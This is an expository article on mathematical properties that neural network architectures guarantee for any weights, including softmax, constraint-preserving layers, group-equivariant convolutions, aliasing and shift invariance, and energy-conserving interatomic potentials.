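# Mathematical Properties That Neural Network Architectures Guarantee by Construction

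## What it means for a property to hold by construction

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function f(x; w) with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, and uses the full list of weights w to compute an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. During training, a program computes a loss, which measures how badly the network does on example data, and repeatedly makes small changes to w to lower the loss. The architecture, which people fix before training, specifies which quantities feed into which others and what arithmetic combines them.

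Nobody can predict which w training will produce, and in a large network nobody can tell from w what the function will do on a new input. But some properties of the function follow from the architecture alone, so a network has them before and after training, even if training goes badly wrong.

A property holds **by construction** if it holds for every weight setting the architecture permits and every allowed input. Let W be the set of permitted weight settings and X the set of allowed inputs. The claim is that for every w in W and every x in X, the network's output f(x; w) has the property. Many useful properties compare the outputs at two inputs, such as an image and a shifted copy of it, and for those the claim covers every pair of inputs in X.

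The networks in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) predict the rate at which a system generates entropy, a rate that cannot be negative under the second law of thermodynamics. The last step of each network passes its result z through the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is positive for every real number z. The network therefore cannot predict a negative rate, whatever the input and however poorly it was trained. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020), an earlier paper on safety rules for networks, states the general point that the guarantee "holds no matter which parameters are chosen".

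### Four weaker or narrower assurances

A tendency learned in training is a property of the particular weights w that training found, and the evidence for it usually comes from a sample of inputs. A penalty for violations in the training loss makes them rarer but does not rule them out. A proof about a trained network can cover every input, but only for one w, so it no longer applies after retraining. A filter outside the network checks or corrects the network's outputs, so the guarantee holds only for the network and filter together.

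*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) compares encouraging a property with a penalty to guaranteeing it by construction. The task was to fit 100 noisy data points with a curve that never falls. Wiedemann et al. generated the data from a curve that slopes slightly downward in the middle, so that the data would conflict with this requirement. They trained each kind of network 100 times from different random starts, then checked the slope at 10,000 points. With plain training, all 100 networks violated the requirement somewhere, on average at about 24% of the points. With a penalty, 98 of the 100 still did. With an architecture that can only represent rising curves, none did.

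The penalized networks broke the rule at only about 0.6% of the points, and their worst downward slope averaged roughly 0.0003. That is good enough for many purposes, but Wiedemann and colleagues have option pricing in mind, where even a slight inconsistency in a learned price surface is a problem for every model built on it. They attribute the persistent violations to "constraint drift". Wherever the network already obeys the rule, the penalty is zero and has no effect, so later training steps can push the curve back into violation. Their own method, which stays active in those regions, showed no violations in any of the 100 runs, though this was checked at 10,000 points and not proved. The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly here, with an average error of 0.085 for the rising-only architecture, compared with 0.078 for the plain network and 0.092 with the penalty.

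Proofs about finished networks can also be hard to find. For networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and so replace negative numbers with zero, deciding whether the output ever falls when an input rises is co-NP-complete (Wurm, 2026, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*). Every known method that always gives the right answer can become impractically slow as the network grows. Questions that range over the weights as well as the inputs fall into a class that theorists believe to be harder still. These results apply to arbitrary networks. Guarantees by construction are claims about all weights, but an engineer who wants one can choose an architecture for which the proof takes only a few lines.

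The same arithmetic can serve as a filter or as a construction. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAffNet* that a correction added after training may give poor results, because the weights were trained without it. They make the correction a layer of the network and train the weights and the layer together. The correction is then part of f, so what it enforces holds by construction.

### Softmax as a first worked example

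Most networks are chains of simpler functions called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a fixed function such as ReLU to each result. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so a three-layer network is the composition f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

In a network that chooses among several answers, the last layer of weights produces one raw score, called a logit, for each answer. Logits can be any real numbers, including negative ones. To turn them into probabilities, the network applies softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum.

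Suppose there are three possible answers and the logits are (2, 0, −1). The exponentials are e² ≈ 7.389, e⁰ = 1 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, which add up to about 8.757. Dividing each by that total gives about (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), three positive numbers that sum to one.

A softmax always gives positive numbers that sum to one, because the exponential of any real number is positive and each output is one exponential's share of the total. This holds for any real logits, so it doesn't matter whether the network's weights are random, well trained or chosen by an attacker. Logits of (−50, 3, 3), for example, give the first answer a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, so a softmax can make an answer very unlikely but can never give it a probability of zero.

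### Building a guarantee layer by layer

Softmax's guarantee depends only on the network's final step. Most properties engineers want concern how the output responds to changes in the input, so they depend on every layer in between. The general procedure is to choose a property that composition preserves, make every layer satisfy it, and then check the input and output ends of the network.

A property survives composition if chaining two functions that have it gives a third that has it too. Two such properties are that the output never falls when the input rises, and that the function stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. If one layer can at most double the distance between two inputs and the next can at most triple it, the two together can stretch it at most sixfold. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with such limits, that if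 no layer stretches distances, neither does the whole network, however deep it is.

Other properties, such as convexity, are not always preserved when functions are composed. The function x² − 1 is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Applying it twice gives (x² − 1)² − 1, which rises from −1 at x = −1 to 0 at x = 0, then falls back to −1 at x = 1, so it is not convex. Designers of convex networks therefore also require that the output of each layer after the first never decrease when its inputs increase, which makes the composition convex.

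The requirement on every layer also covers parts that are easy to overlook, such as the skip connections that many networks use to add a layer's input back onto its output. If the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1, the sum can stretch them by a factor of up to 2, so the guarantee is lost unless the design accounts for the skip connection.

A property proved for the network can also weaken or fail when the steps before and after it are included. Software often rescales the data before the network receives it. Dividing every pixel value by 0.25 multiplies every distance by four, so a limit proved for the network is four times weaker when restated for the original image. After the network, a softmax can undo a property of the logits. If a change in the input raises two logits from (1, 0) to (2, 3), both increase as the designer intended, but the probability of the first answer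 falls from about 0.73 to about 0.27.

Four devices do most of the work of making a layer comply.

Sharing weights means using the same number in several places. For example, the score w·x₁ + w·x₂ uses w for both inputs, so swapping x₁ and x₂ cannot change the score, whatever the value of w.

When a network's weights must satisfy some condition, a fixed map can compute them from parameters that are free to take any value. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026), a project that learns how materials deform, needs weights that are never negative, but ordinary training would eventually make some of them negative. Training therefore adjusts the free parameters, and each weight is the softplus of its parameter, a function whose output is always positive. More elaborate maps keep whole weight matrices bounded. Brau and colleagues note that engineers can often compute the weights once when training ends and store them,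 so the map need not slow down the trained network.

Masking a connection means permanently fixing its weight at zero. If no unmasked path leads from an input to an output, the output cannot depend on that input, whatever the remaining weights are.

The last device is an optimizer (the program that updates the weights) that starts with weights in an allowed set W and keeps them in W after every update. The guarantee covers the weights in W and, unlike the guarantees from the other devices, depends on the training software. If someone later adjusts the same network with an ordinary optimizer, the weights can leave W without any warning.

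Building in a property deliberately narrows the range of functions that the network can represent, but a careless design also excludes functions that have the property. Ideally, the restricted networks keep universal approximation within the limits, meaning that they can come as close as wanted to every function of the permitted kind. HardNet achieves this for certain linear constraints by appending a step that moves the output of an ordinary network to where the constraints hold. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) reports that this result assumes the constraints never contradict or duplicate one another. Wiedemann and colleagues observe that architectures that can represent only functions obeying a given rule exist for just a few elementary kinds of rule.

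### Why engineers want such guarantees

The closest comparison in ordinary software is the memory-safe programming language. In the older languages C and C++, a program can mistakenly read or write memory it should not access, such as memory past the end of a list or memory it has already released. Attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Programmers can find and fix them one at a time, but a memory-safe language such as Rust removes the whole class. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a running program, rejects code that could make most of these mistakes, and automatic checks stop others as the program runs. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) writes that such languages prevent these problems "from the outset", and *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls adopting them the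 most comprehensive mitigation available.

Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, counted one potential memory-safety vulnerability in roughly 5 million lines of Rust in Google's Android system, and Google's engineers caught it before release. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust estimate is rough because it rests on a single case, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its faults. Still, the Rust code would need several thousand undiscovered vulnerabilities to match the C and C++ rate.

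The same choice applies to neural networks. When testers find an input on which a network misbehaves, engineers can add that input to the training data and retrain, which fixes the behavior on that input but may not fix it on similar ones. Alternatively, they can use an architecture that makes the misbehavior impossible on any input.

Rust also illustrates two questions to ask about any such guarantee: whether it holds in the running system, and what it implies.

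A programming language's rules protect programs only if the compiler enforces them correctly. In December 2026, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that researchers at Anthropic had found unknown bugs in the Rust compiler. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), one of them let a five-line program read memory it had already freed, even though the program used only the part of the language that is supposed to be safe. The bug was more than seven years old. A month earlier, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) had described similar bugs in Rust's standard library, much of which relies on unchecked code.

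A property proved for a network can fail in the deployed program because, as Brau and colleagues remark, the proofs are about real numbers, while the program uses rounded ones. For example, softmax outputs are always positive in exact arithmetic. If one logit is 200 below another, its exact probability is at most about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer returns zero.

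The second question remains even when the enforcement is perfect. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, gives the example of a programmer who forgets to check that only administrators can open the administrators' page. Memory safety doesn't prevent this mistake, which can happen in any language. Similarly, softmax guarantees positive numbers that sum to one even in a network with random weights, whose output of 0.844 is worthless as a forecast.

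## Building in symmetry with convolution and group convolution

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognizing images, share weights by applying the same small set at every position in the image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Shifting an image is a symmetry, as is swapping the two inputs of the score w·x₁ + w·x₂. Group theory describes both, along with rotations and reflections, using one definition.

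### Groups and equivariance

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, an inverse that undoes each transformation, and the result of doing any transformation after another. The shifts of an endless grid by whole pixels form a group, but the rightward shifts alone do not, because no rightward shift undoes another. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees also form a group. Esteves (2020), in *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks*, also gives the rotations of three-dimensional space and the n! reorderings of n symbols as examples.

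A group acts on data when each transformation g turns an input x into another input g·x, and applying h and then g has the same effect as applying the combined transformation gh. The action depends on the kind of data. A quarter turn moves the pixels of a photograph, but on a wind map it also rotates each arrow it moves.

A function f is equivariant if, for every g in the group and every input x,

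f(g·x) = g·f(x).

A network f is equivariant to a transformation g if transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output: f(g·x) = g·f(x). The outputs may be a different kind of object from the inputs, so the designer must specify how g acts on them. If g leaves the outputs unchanged, the equation becomes f(g·x) = f(x), which is invariance. A network that outlines a tumor in a scan should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline should move with the tumor, whereas a network that names the animal in a photograph should be invariant to them.

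If f₁ and f₂ are equivariant, then so is their composition, because f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)). A designer who wants an invariant network therefore usually makes every layer equivariant and adds one invariant step at the end, such as an average over all positions. Making the early layers invariant would discard too much information. Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that one cannot determine from invariant features whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement.

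### Why convolution commutes with shifts

A convolution layer slides a small filter of weights ψ along its input x. Its output at position p is

(x ⋆ ψ)(p) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(q − p).

Mathematicians call this operation cross-correlation and use "convolution" for the version with the filter reversed, but in machine learning both are called convolution. The weight on each input value depends only on the offset q − p, so the same weights are used at every position.

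Let T be a shift by t places, so that (Tx)(q) = x(q − t). Then

(Tx ⋆ ψ)(p) = Σ_q x(q − t) ψ(q − p) = Σ_r x(r) ψ(r − (p − t)) = (x ⋆ ψ)(p − t).

The middle step renames q − t as r. This only relabels the terms of the sum, provided the positions go on forever or wrap around. The result is the original output shifted by t. The proof holds for any ψ, including every filter that training could produce.

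In the circular signal (0, 3, 1, 0), the last value is the left neighbor of the first. A filter that subtracts from each value its left neighbor outputs (0, 3, −2, −1). Shifting the input one place to the right gives (0, 0, 3, 1), and the filter then outputs (−1, 0, 3, −2), which is the first output shifted one place to the right.

The other usual parts of a layer preserve this property if they treat all positions alike, as adding the same constant everywhere and applying ReLU both do. ReLU turns the two outputs above into (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0), which both sum to 3. Averaging or summing over all positions at the end of the network therefore gives exact invariance, but a final layer with separate weights for each position does not.

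Sharing weights also makes the layer much smaller. A layer that connects every pixel of a 32 × 32 image to every position of an output of the same size has over a million weights, while a 3 × 3 filter has nine.

### Group convolution for quarter turns

Convolution is not equivariant to rotation. For example, the filter "value minus left neighbor" responds to vertical edges but gives no response after a quarter turn makes them horizontal. Cohen and Welling addressed this by applying each filter in all four orientations and keeping all four results.

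A four-pixel image shows how group convolution handles quarter turns. Read clockwise from the top left, its values are 5, 1, 2 and 0. The filter "top left minus top right" gives 5 − 1 = 4. Turning the filter clockwise by a quarter turn makes it "top right minus bottom right", which gives −1, and two more turns give 2 and −5. The four responses are therefore (4, −1, 2, −5). If the image is turned clockwise by a quarter turn, it reads 0, 5, 1, 2, and the same four filters give (−5, 4, −1, 2). Rotating the image has shifted the list of responses cyclically by one place, and the largest response is still 4.

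On a full-sized image, each of the four responses is a whole map of values. A quarter turn of the image turns each map and also moves it to the next of the four slots. The general formula replaces the offset q − p with g⁻¹q, the position q after undoing the transformation g:

(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_q x(q) ψ(g⁻¹q).

Here g ranges over all combinations of a shift and a quarter turn, so the output has one value for every element of the group. The inputs and filters of later layers are also functions on the group, and the sum runs over group elements h:

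(x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_h x(h) ψ(g⁻¹h).

The proof has the same form as before. If u is any transformation in the group, then (u·x)(h) = x(u⁻¹h), and substituting h = uk gives

(u·x ⋆ ψ)(g) = Σ_k x(k) ψ(g⁻¹uk) = Σ_k x(k) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = (x ⋆ ψ)(u⁻¹g),

which is the original output transformed by u.

Cohen and Welling tested the method on randomly rotated handwritten digits, with 10,000 for training and 50,000 for testing. An ordinary seven-layer convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. When they replaced its layers with quarter-turn convolutions and halved the number of filters to keep the number of weights about the same, the error fell to 2.28%. The best earlier result was 3.98%. A third network took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, so its features were invariant to quarter turns from the start. Its error was 3.21%, which supports the advice to leave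 invariance until the end.

The guarantee covered only quarter turns, so the network still had to learn to handle the angles in between. The experiment is also a decade old and used tiny networks, so it doesn't establish whether built-in symmetry still helps with far more data and computing power.

### Why equivariant linear layers must be convolutions

Every linear layer that is equivariant to shifts is a convolution. In the four-value example, a general linear layer computes Σ_q κ(p, q) x(q) from a table κ of sixteen weights. If the layer is equivariant to every shift, then κ(p + t, q + t) must equal κ(p, q) for every t, so each weight depends only on the offset q − p. That leaves four free weights, which form the convolution's filter.

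Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, proved a general version: a network is equivariant to a group if and only if every layer is a generalized convolution. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each layer is a linear map followed by a fixed function that acts on each value separately.
- The group can carry any position in a layer to any other position in that layer.
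- The group is compact, as finite groups and groups of rotations are.

The shifts of an infinite plane are not compact, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis covers them with small changes.

Cohen, Geiger and Weiler (2018), in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces*, extended the result to features that themselves turn with the image, like the arrows on the wind map. They also replaced the requirement that the group be compact with a weaker one, that it be locally compact and unimodular, which the shifts of the plane satisfy. Their proof is the argument about κ above, with integrals in place of sums.

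These theorems allow two ways to build in symmetry without convolution. First, Kondor and Trivedi's definition requires the values in every layer to transform with the input, but a network can have an invariant output without this. For example, running any network on all four quarter turns of an image and averaging the outputs gives exact invariance to quarter turns, but takes four times the computation. Second, the layers need not be linear. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) extends the theory to non-linear layers, and some forms of attention, the central operation in transformer networks, are equivariant without being convolutions.

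### Continuous rotations and reordering

A layer can't keep one map per transformation when there are infinitely many, as with rotations by any angle. Steerable filters avoid this problem by using a few maps to represent every angle. For example, the slope of an image in direction θ is cos θ times its horizontal slope plus sin θ times its vertical slope, so two maps are enough to compute the slope at every angle, and rotating the image mixes them in a known way. More generally, equivariance imposes linear equations on a filter. *Structure preserving deep learning* (2020) describes solving these equations before training to find a basis of allowed filters. Training then learns the weight of each basis filter, and any weights give an equivariant layer.

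The functions between the layers must also preserve the symmetry. Applying ReLU separately to the horizontal and vertical slopes would break it, but rescaling each slope vector by a function of its length would not. The guarantee is exact only for continuous images, because rotating a grid of pixels by 30 degrees requires estimating values between the pixels.

Reordering is a symmetry of sets, and also of graphs, whose points have no natural order. The argument about κ still works when there are many reorderings, such as the 3,628,800 orderings of ten items. A reordering can move any pair of different items to any other such pair, so all weights between different items must be equal, and so must all weights from an item to itself. If each item is one number, the layer's output for item i is a·xᵢ + b·Σⱼxⱼ, which has only two weights. With a = 2 and b = 1, the input (1, 4, 2) gives (9, 15,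 11), and swapping the first two inputs swaps the first two outputs. Kondor and Trivedi call invariance to reordering "a hard constraint" for networks that work on graphs.

### How stride and padding break the guarantee

Most convolutional networks shrink their maps from layer to layer, which saves memory and computation and lets later filters cover more of the image. They usually do this with a stride of 2, which keeps only every second value in each direction. In the earlier example, the outputs before and after the shift were (0, 3, −2, −1) and (−1, 0, 3, −2). Keeping the first and third values of each gives (0, −2) and (−1, 3), which are not shifts of each other. Their sums also differ, so averaging at the end no longer gives invariance.

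A layer with stride 2 is still equivariant to shifts by an even number of pixels. For example, shifting the original input by two places gives (−2, 0) after subsampling, which is (0, −2) shifted by one. Each further halving of the resolution doubles the required multiple. After five halvings in total, the network is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which make up one in 1,024 of the possible two-dimensional shifts. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) put the combined subsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, which leaves one shift in 3,600.

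Max-pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its largest value, has the same fault. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, splits it into two steps: taking the maximum at every position, which is equivariant, and then discarding most of the results, which breaks the equivariance. Pooling (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) in pairs gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but pooling the same sequence shifted by one place gives (1, 1, 1, 1).

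The underlying problem is aliasing, the effect that makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. The signal (1, −1, 1, −1) alternates as fast as its grid allows. Keeping every second value gives (1, 1), or (−1, −1) after a shift by one position, so a rapid oscillation becomes a constant whose sign depends on where the sampling started. By the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if they are at least twice as frequent as its fastest oscillation. Convolutional networks usually downsample without enforcing this condition.

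Image edges are a separate cause. A filter at the edge extends past the image, and networks usually fill the missing positions with zeros. If the left neighbor of the first value is zero, rather than the last value in the circle, then (0, 3, 1, 0) still gives (0, 3, −2, −1), but the shifted input (0, 0, 3, 1) gives (0, 0, 3, −2). The −1 is now missing, so the sum changes from 0 to 1. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, note that such differences grow and spread inward from layer to layer, until the network loses its invariance even without subsampling.

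### How often a one-pixel shift changes the prediction

Azulay and Weiss moved or resized 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel, a change people cannot see, and checked whether the top predictions of six trained networks changed. In the worst cases, the top prediction changed almost 30% of the time.

How often the prediction changed depended heavily on the test. The 30% figure comes from a test that shrank a photograph and placed it on a black background, a kind of image the networks had not seen in training. When Azulay and Weiss instead shifted an ordinary crop of the photograph, the prediction changed about 5% to 14% of the time.

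All six networks had trained on random crops of the training images, a form of data augmentation that might have taught them to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that the networks had learned to do so mainly for images like those in the training set. Photographers tend to center their subject and fill the frame with it. The networks were almost invariant to shifts on pictures composed this way, but their failure rate approached 30% on unusual pictures.

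Azulay and Weiss also tested anti-aliased networks, which blur each feature map before subsampling it. A one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time for pictures placed on a black background at an unfamiliar size, and up to 20% of the time for unusual pictures in the crop test. They also trained a small network without any subsampling. It was exactly invariant, even for images unlike its training data, and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, but they judged that this approach requires too much computation for large images.

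Larger models and datasets have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight camera movement by shifting the crop of a larger photograph by one pixel, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered. For DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, a random one-pixel movement changed the predicted category 2.4% of the time. Choosing the worst one-pixel movement for each picture raised this to 6.6%. The model's internal description of the picture was less stable. When they used it to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same category, some one-pixel movement changed the result for about 38% of pictures.

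### The repairs and the shifts they cover

To repair this, Zhang blurs each map just before subsampling. Averaging each value of (0, 3, −2, −1) with its left neighbor and then keeping every second result gives (−0.5, 0.5). The shifted version gives (−1.5, 1.5). Both now sum to 0, so averaging over positions at this point would give an invariant result. But a ReLU applied next would change the outputs to (0, 0.5) and (0, 1.5), and the sums would differ again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a stronger blur and show that even an ideal filter does not solve the problem.

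Blurring therefore makes the network's output more stable under shifts, but the exact guarantee still covers only shifts by multiples of the total stride. For ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer network, Zhang found that blurring raised consistency (the share of cases in which two shifted copies of an image get the same label) by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points.

*Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) observes that subsampling cannot be equivariant if it keeps the same positions for every input. Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive polyphase sampling instead chooses positions based on the input values. For a stride of 2 in one dimension, it compares the values at the even positions with those at the odd positions and keeps the set with the larger sum of squares. From (0, 3, −2, −1), the candidates are (0, −2) and (3, −1), with sums of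 squares 4 and 10, so it keeps (3, −1). From the shifted signal (−1, 0, 3, −2), it keeps (−1, 3), which is (3, −1) shifted circularly by one place. The shift swaps which set is at the even positions but leaves the sums of squares unchanged, so the method selects the same values. ReLU preserves this equivariance because it receives the same values in both cases. Images have four candidate grids instead of two.

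The resulting networks were 100% consistent under circular shifts by whole pixels, even before training, except when two candidates tied. Ties affected 2 of 50,000 images in one network and 10 in another. The guarantee no longer applied with ordinary zero padding and shifted crops. Consistency on a set of small images then fell to between 92% and 97%, which was still better than the unmodified networks.

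A moving camera rarely shifts the scene by a whole number of pixels. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) therefore treat each feature map as samples of a smooth underlying signal and require equivariance to shifts of that signal by any distance. Blurring before subsampling preserves this equivariance in the linear steps. ReLU and similar functions can break it because they can create oscillations of unlimited frequency, which no finite grid can represent. Squaring a wave only doubles its frequency, so the network replaces these functions with a quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x². It resamples the map onto a finer grid, applies the quadratic, filters out the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent, and returns to that grid. This creates no aliasing, so the equivariance proof holds for any values of the three coefficients.

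The network was 100% consistent under circular shifts by whole and half pixels. Under half-pixel shifts, the same base network was only 93.2% consistent with adaptive sampling, compared with 92.0% when unmodified. The stronger guarantee reduced ImageNet accuracy from 82.12% to 81.04% and increased training time from 84 to 418 hours.

Vision transformers need further changes. They cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Many also deliberately break the symmetry by adding a code for each patch's absolute position. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) replaces the patch step with a series of small, filtered reductions, removes the position codes and changes the attention. Ordinary attention compares every position with every other one. The new version multiplies features together and sums the products over all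 positions, which gives a table of numbers that a circular shift cannot change. It then uses the table to mix the features in the same way at every position.

Quadratic functions made this model much less accurate, so Michaeli and Soudry kept the standard function, GELU, with filtering around it. As a result, the model is not exactly invariant by construction, but its measured results are excellent. The larger version kept its prediction for 99.5% of images under random whole-pixel shifts and 99.4% under half-pixel shifts, compared with 91.4% and 89.8% for the original.

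| Repair | Shifts covered exactly | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| No subsampling (Azulay and Weiss) | Whole-pixel, if circular or with enough blank margin | Too much computation for large images |
| Blurring (Zhang) | Circular, by multiples of the total stride | Little; accuracy rose |
| Adaptive sampling (Chaman and Dokmanić) | Circular, whole-pixel, except ties | Training time up from 84 to 93 hours in one comparison |
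| Alias-free convolutional network (Michaeli and colleagues) | Circular, any distance, with ideal interpolation | 1.08 points of accuracy; about 5 times the training time |
| Alias-free vision transformer (Michaeli and Soudry) | Circular, by multiples of the patch width | 0.2 points of accuracy; about 7 times the training time |

None of these guarantees covers real camera movement, which brings new content into the picture and removes some of the old. Michaeli and colleagues point out that exact invariance is impossible in that case, since the object may leave the frame. Circular shifts match real movement in a few settings, such as an object on a uniform background or a 360-degree panorama. Elsewhere the benefit is partial. The alias-free convolutional network's proof covers every circular shift, but in Shifman and Weiss's similar-image test, at least one one-pixel camera movement changed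 its result for about 10% of pictures, compared with 38% for DINOv2.

Shifman and Weiss propose a method that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every smaller crop of the picture, and only the crop with the highest score goes to the network. Two photographs that differ by a slight camera movement have most of their crops in common, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. This cut DINOv2's 38% to about 5% but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Work on the architectures also continues. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still treats aliasing and inconsistent sampling as the two faults to fix.

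### Testing a network for equivariance

One can test a network for equivariance by checking the definition, f(g·x) = g·f(x), on a sample of inputs. A single clear failure disproves equivariance, though passing on a sample does not prove it. Mistakes in a supposedly equivariant network tend to show up immediately.

1. Write down the exact claim: which transformations, how the image edges behave, and what each transformation should do to the output. It is enough to test transformations that generate the rest, such as a one-pixel shift in each direction and one quarter turn. If a network is equivariant to two transformations, it is equivariant to their combination.

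2. Compute f(g·x) and g·f(x) and compare the raw numbers. Predicted labels are too coarse, because a label can stay the same while the logits change. Small differences will appear from rounding. Repeating the test with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers shrinks rounding errors enormously and leaves a real violation about the same size.

3. Run the test on an untrained network. A trained network may pass because it has learned the symmetry for typical images, but random weights have learned nothing. Every weight should be random, including those that normally start at zero, since a separate constant for each position is invisible while all the constants are zero. Random noise makes a good input, and different inputs should give clearly different outputs, because a network with constant output passes any test of invariance.

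4. If the test fails, repeat it after each layer. Zhang did this with an image classifier and found perfect equivariance up to the first subsampling step and a loss at each one after that. Michaeli and colleagues did it with half-pixel shifts. Their network showed practically no difference at any layer, while the unmodified network and the one with adaptive sampling differed by at least 50% throughout.

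The trained network then needs testing on the transformations it will meet in use, such as shifted crops, which no proof covers. Testing with random shifts measures how often the network will fail in ordinary conditions. Searching for the worst shift of each image measures how often someone could make it fail by deliberately moving the picture. This failure rate is always at least as high.

General-purpose scores cannot replace the direct comparison. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures how well a linear map can recover a layer's response to a transformed image from its response to the original. This helps show where a network keeps or loses spatial information, without requiring knowledge of the transformation. But any linear relation between the two responses can produce a high score, whereas equivariance requires a particular relation, fixed in advance. An ordinary network with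 no guarantee of equivariance to rotation or scaling scored about 0.95 out of 1 in its early layers under small rotations, shifts and changes of scale.

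## Building in a physical law or learning it from data

The laws that govern atoms are exact, unlike the shift symmetry of photographs, which holds only roughly. Rotating an isolated molecule or swapping two of its atoms of the same element leaves its energy unchanged. Chemists now simulate molecules and materials with machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are networks that take the positions and elements of a group of atoms and predict the group's energy and the force on each atom. These networks are trained on quantum-mechanical calculations and then replace them, using a small fraction of the computation. Some developers build the physical laws into the architecture, and others leave the network to learn them from data. Both groups have trained on very large datasets, so this field is a good place to compare the two approaches.

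### Conserving energy with a single energy function

Let r be the list of all atomic positions and V(r) the energy that the network predicts for them. A network of the type called conservative has no separate output for forces. It computes them as the negative gradient of V,

F = −∇V(r),

so each atom feels a push in the direction in which V falls fastest. Software finds this gradient by automatic differentiation, the same procedure that computes how the loss depends on the weights during training.

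Total energy is then conserved. When the atoms move with velocities v, their kinetic energy changes at the rate F·v and V changes at the rate ∇V·v. The total changes at the rate (F + ∇V)·v, which is zero because F = −∇V. This holds for any weights, so even with random weights the atoms would conserve energy, though they would not behave like any real substance. The symmetries of V also constrain the forces. If shifting the whole group of atoms leaves V unchanged, the forces add up to zero, and if rotating the group leaves V unchanged, the forces rotate with it.

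The proof assumes that time is continuous and V is smooth, and software can violate both assumptions. A simulation moves the atoms in short steps, which makes the total energy fluctuate a little but normally does not make it drift. The energy can drift, however, if V is not smooth. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) describes a version of the potential ORB-v3 whose energy drifts even though its forces are gradients. In this version, the software limits how many neighbors it counts for each atom, which puts small jumps into V.

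### What goes wrong when a network predicts forces directly

Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network after the forward pass. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) estimate in *The dark side of the forces* that this takes two to three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. Because a simulation needs new forces at every step and can run for a million steps, several teams have built networks with an extra output that predicts the forces directly. This design doesn't guarantee that the forces derive from an energy function.

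The difference shows in the Jacobian J of the forces, the matrix of rates at which each force component changes with each coordinate. If the forces are the gradient of −V, the entries of J are second derivatives of −V, so J must be symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter.

A particle in a plane with potential energy V = x² + xy experiences the force (−2x − y, −x), and the two off-diagonal entries of J are both −1. If a network predicts the force directly and gets one coefficient wrong by 10%, it might output (−2x − y, −1.1x). The off-diagonal entries are then −1 and −1.1, so no energy function produces these forces. Each time the particle goes clockwise around a circle of radius 1, the forces add 0.1π ≈ 0.31 units of energy.

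Bigi and colleagues measure the asymmetry as

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 for conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part, and the faulty particle scores about 0.028. For liquid water, the values were 0.004 for a direct-force network that they had trained on water, 0.015 for the general-purpose potential ORB-v2 and 0.032 for an older design. These figures look harmless, but they average over all pairs of atoms. For atoms far apart, the asymmetric part was about as large as the interaction itself, which affects the slow collective motions that chemists often care about most.

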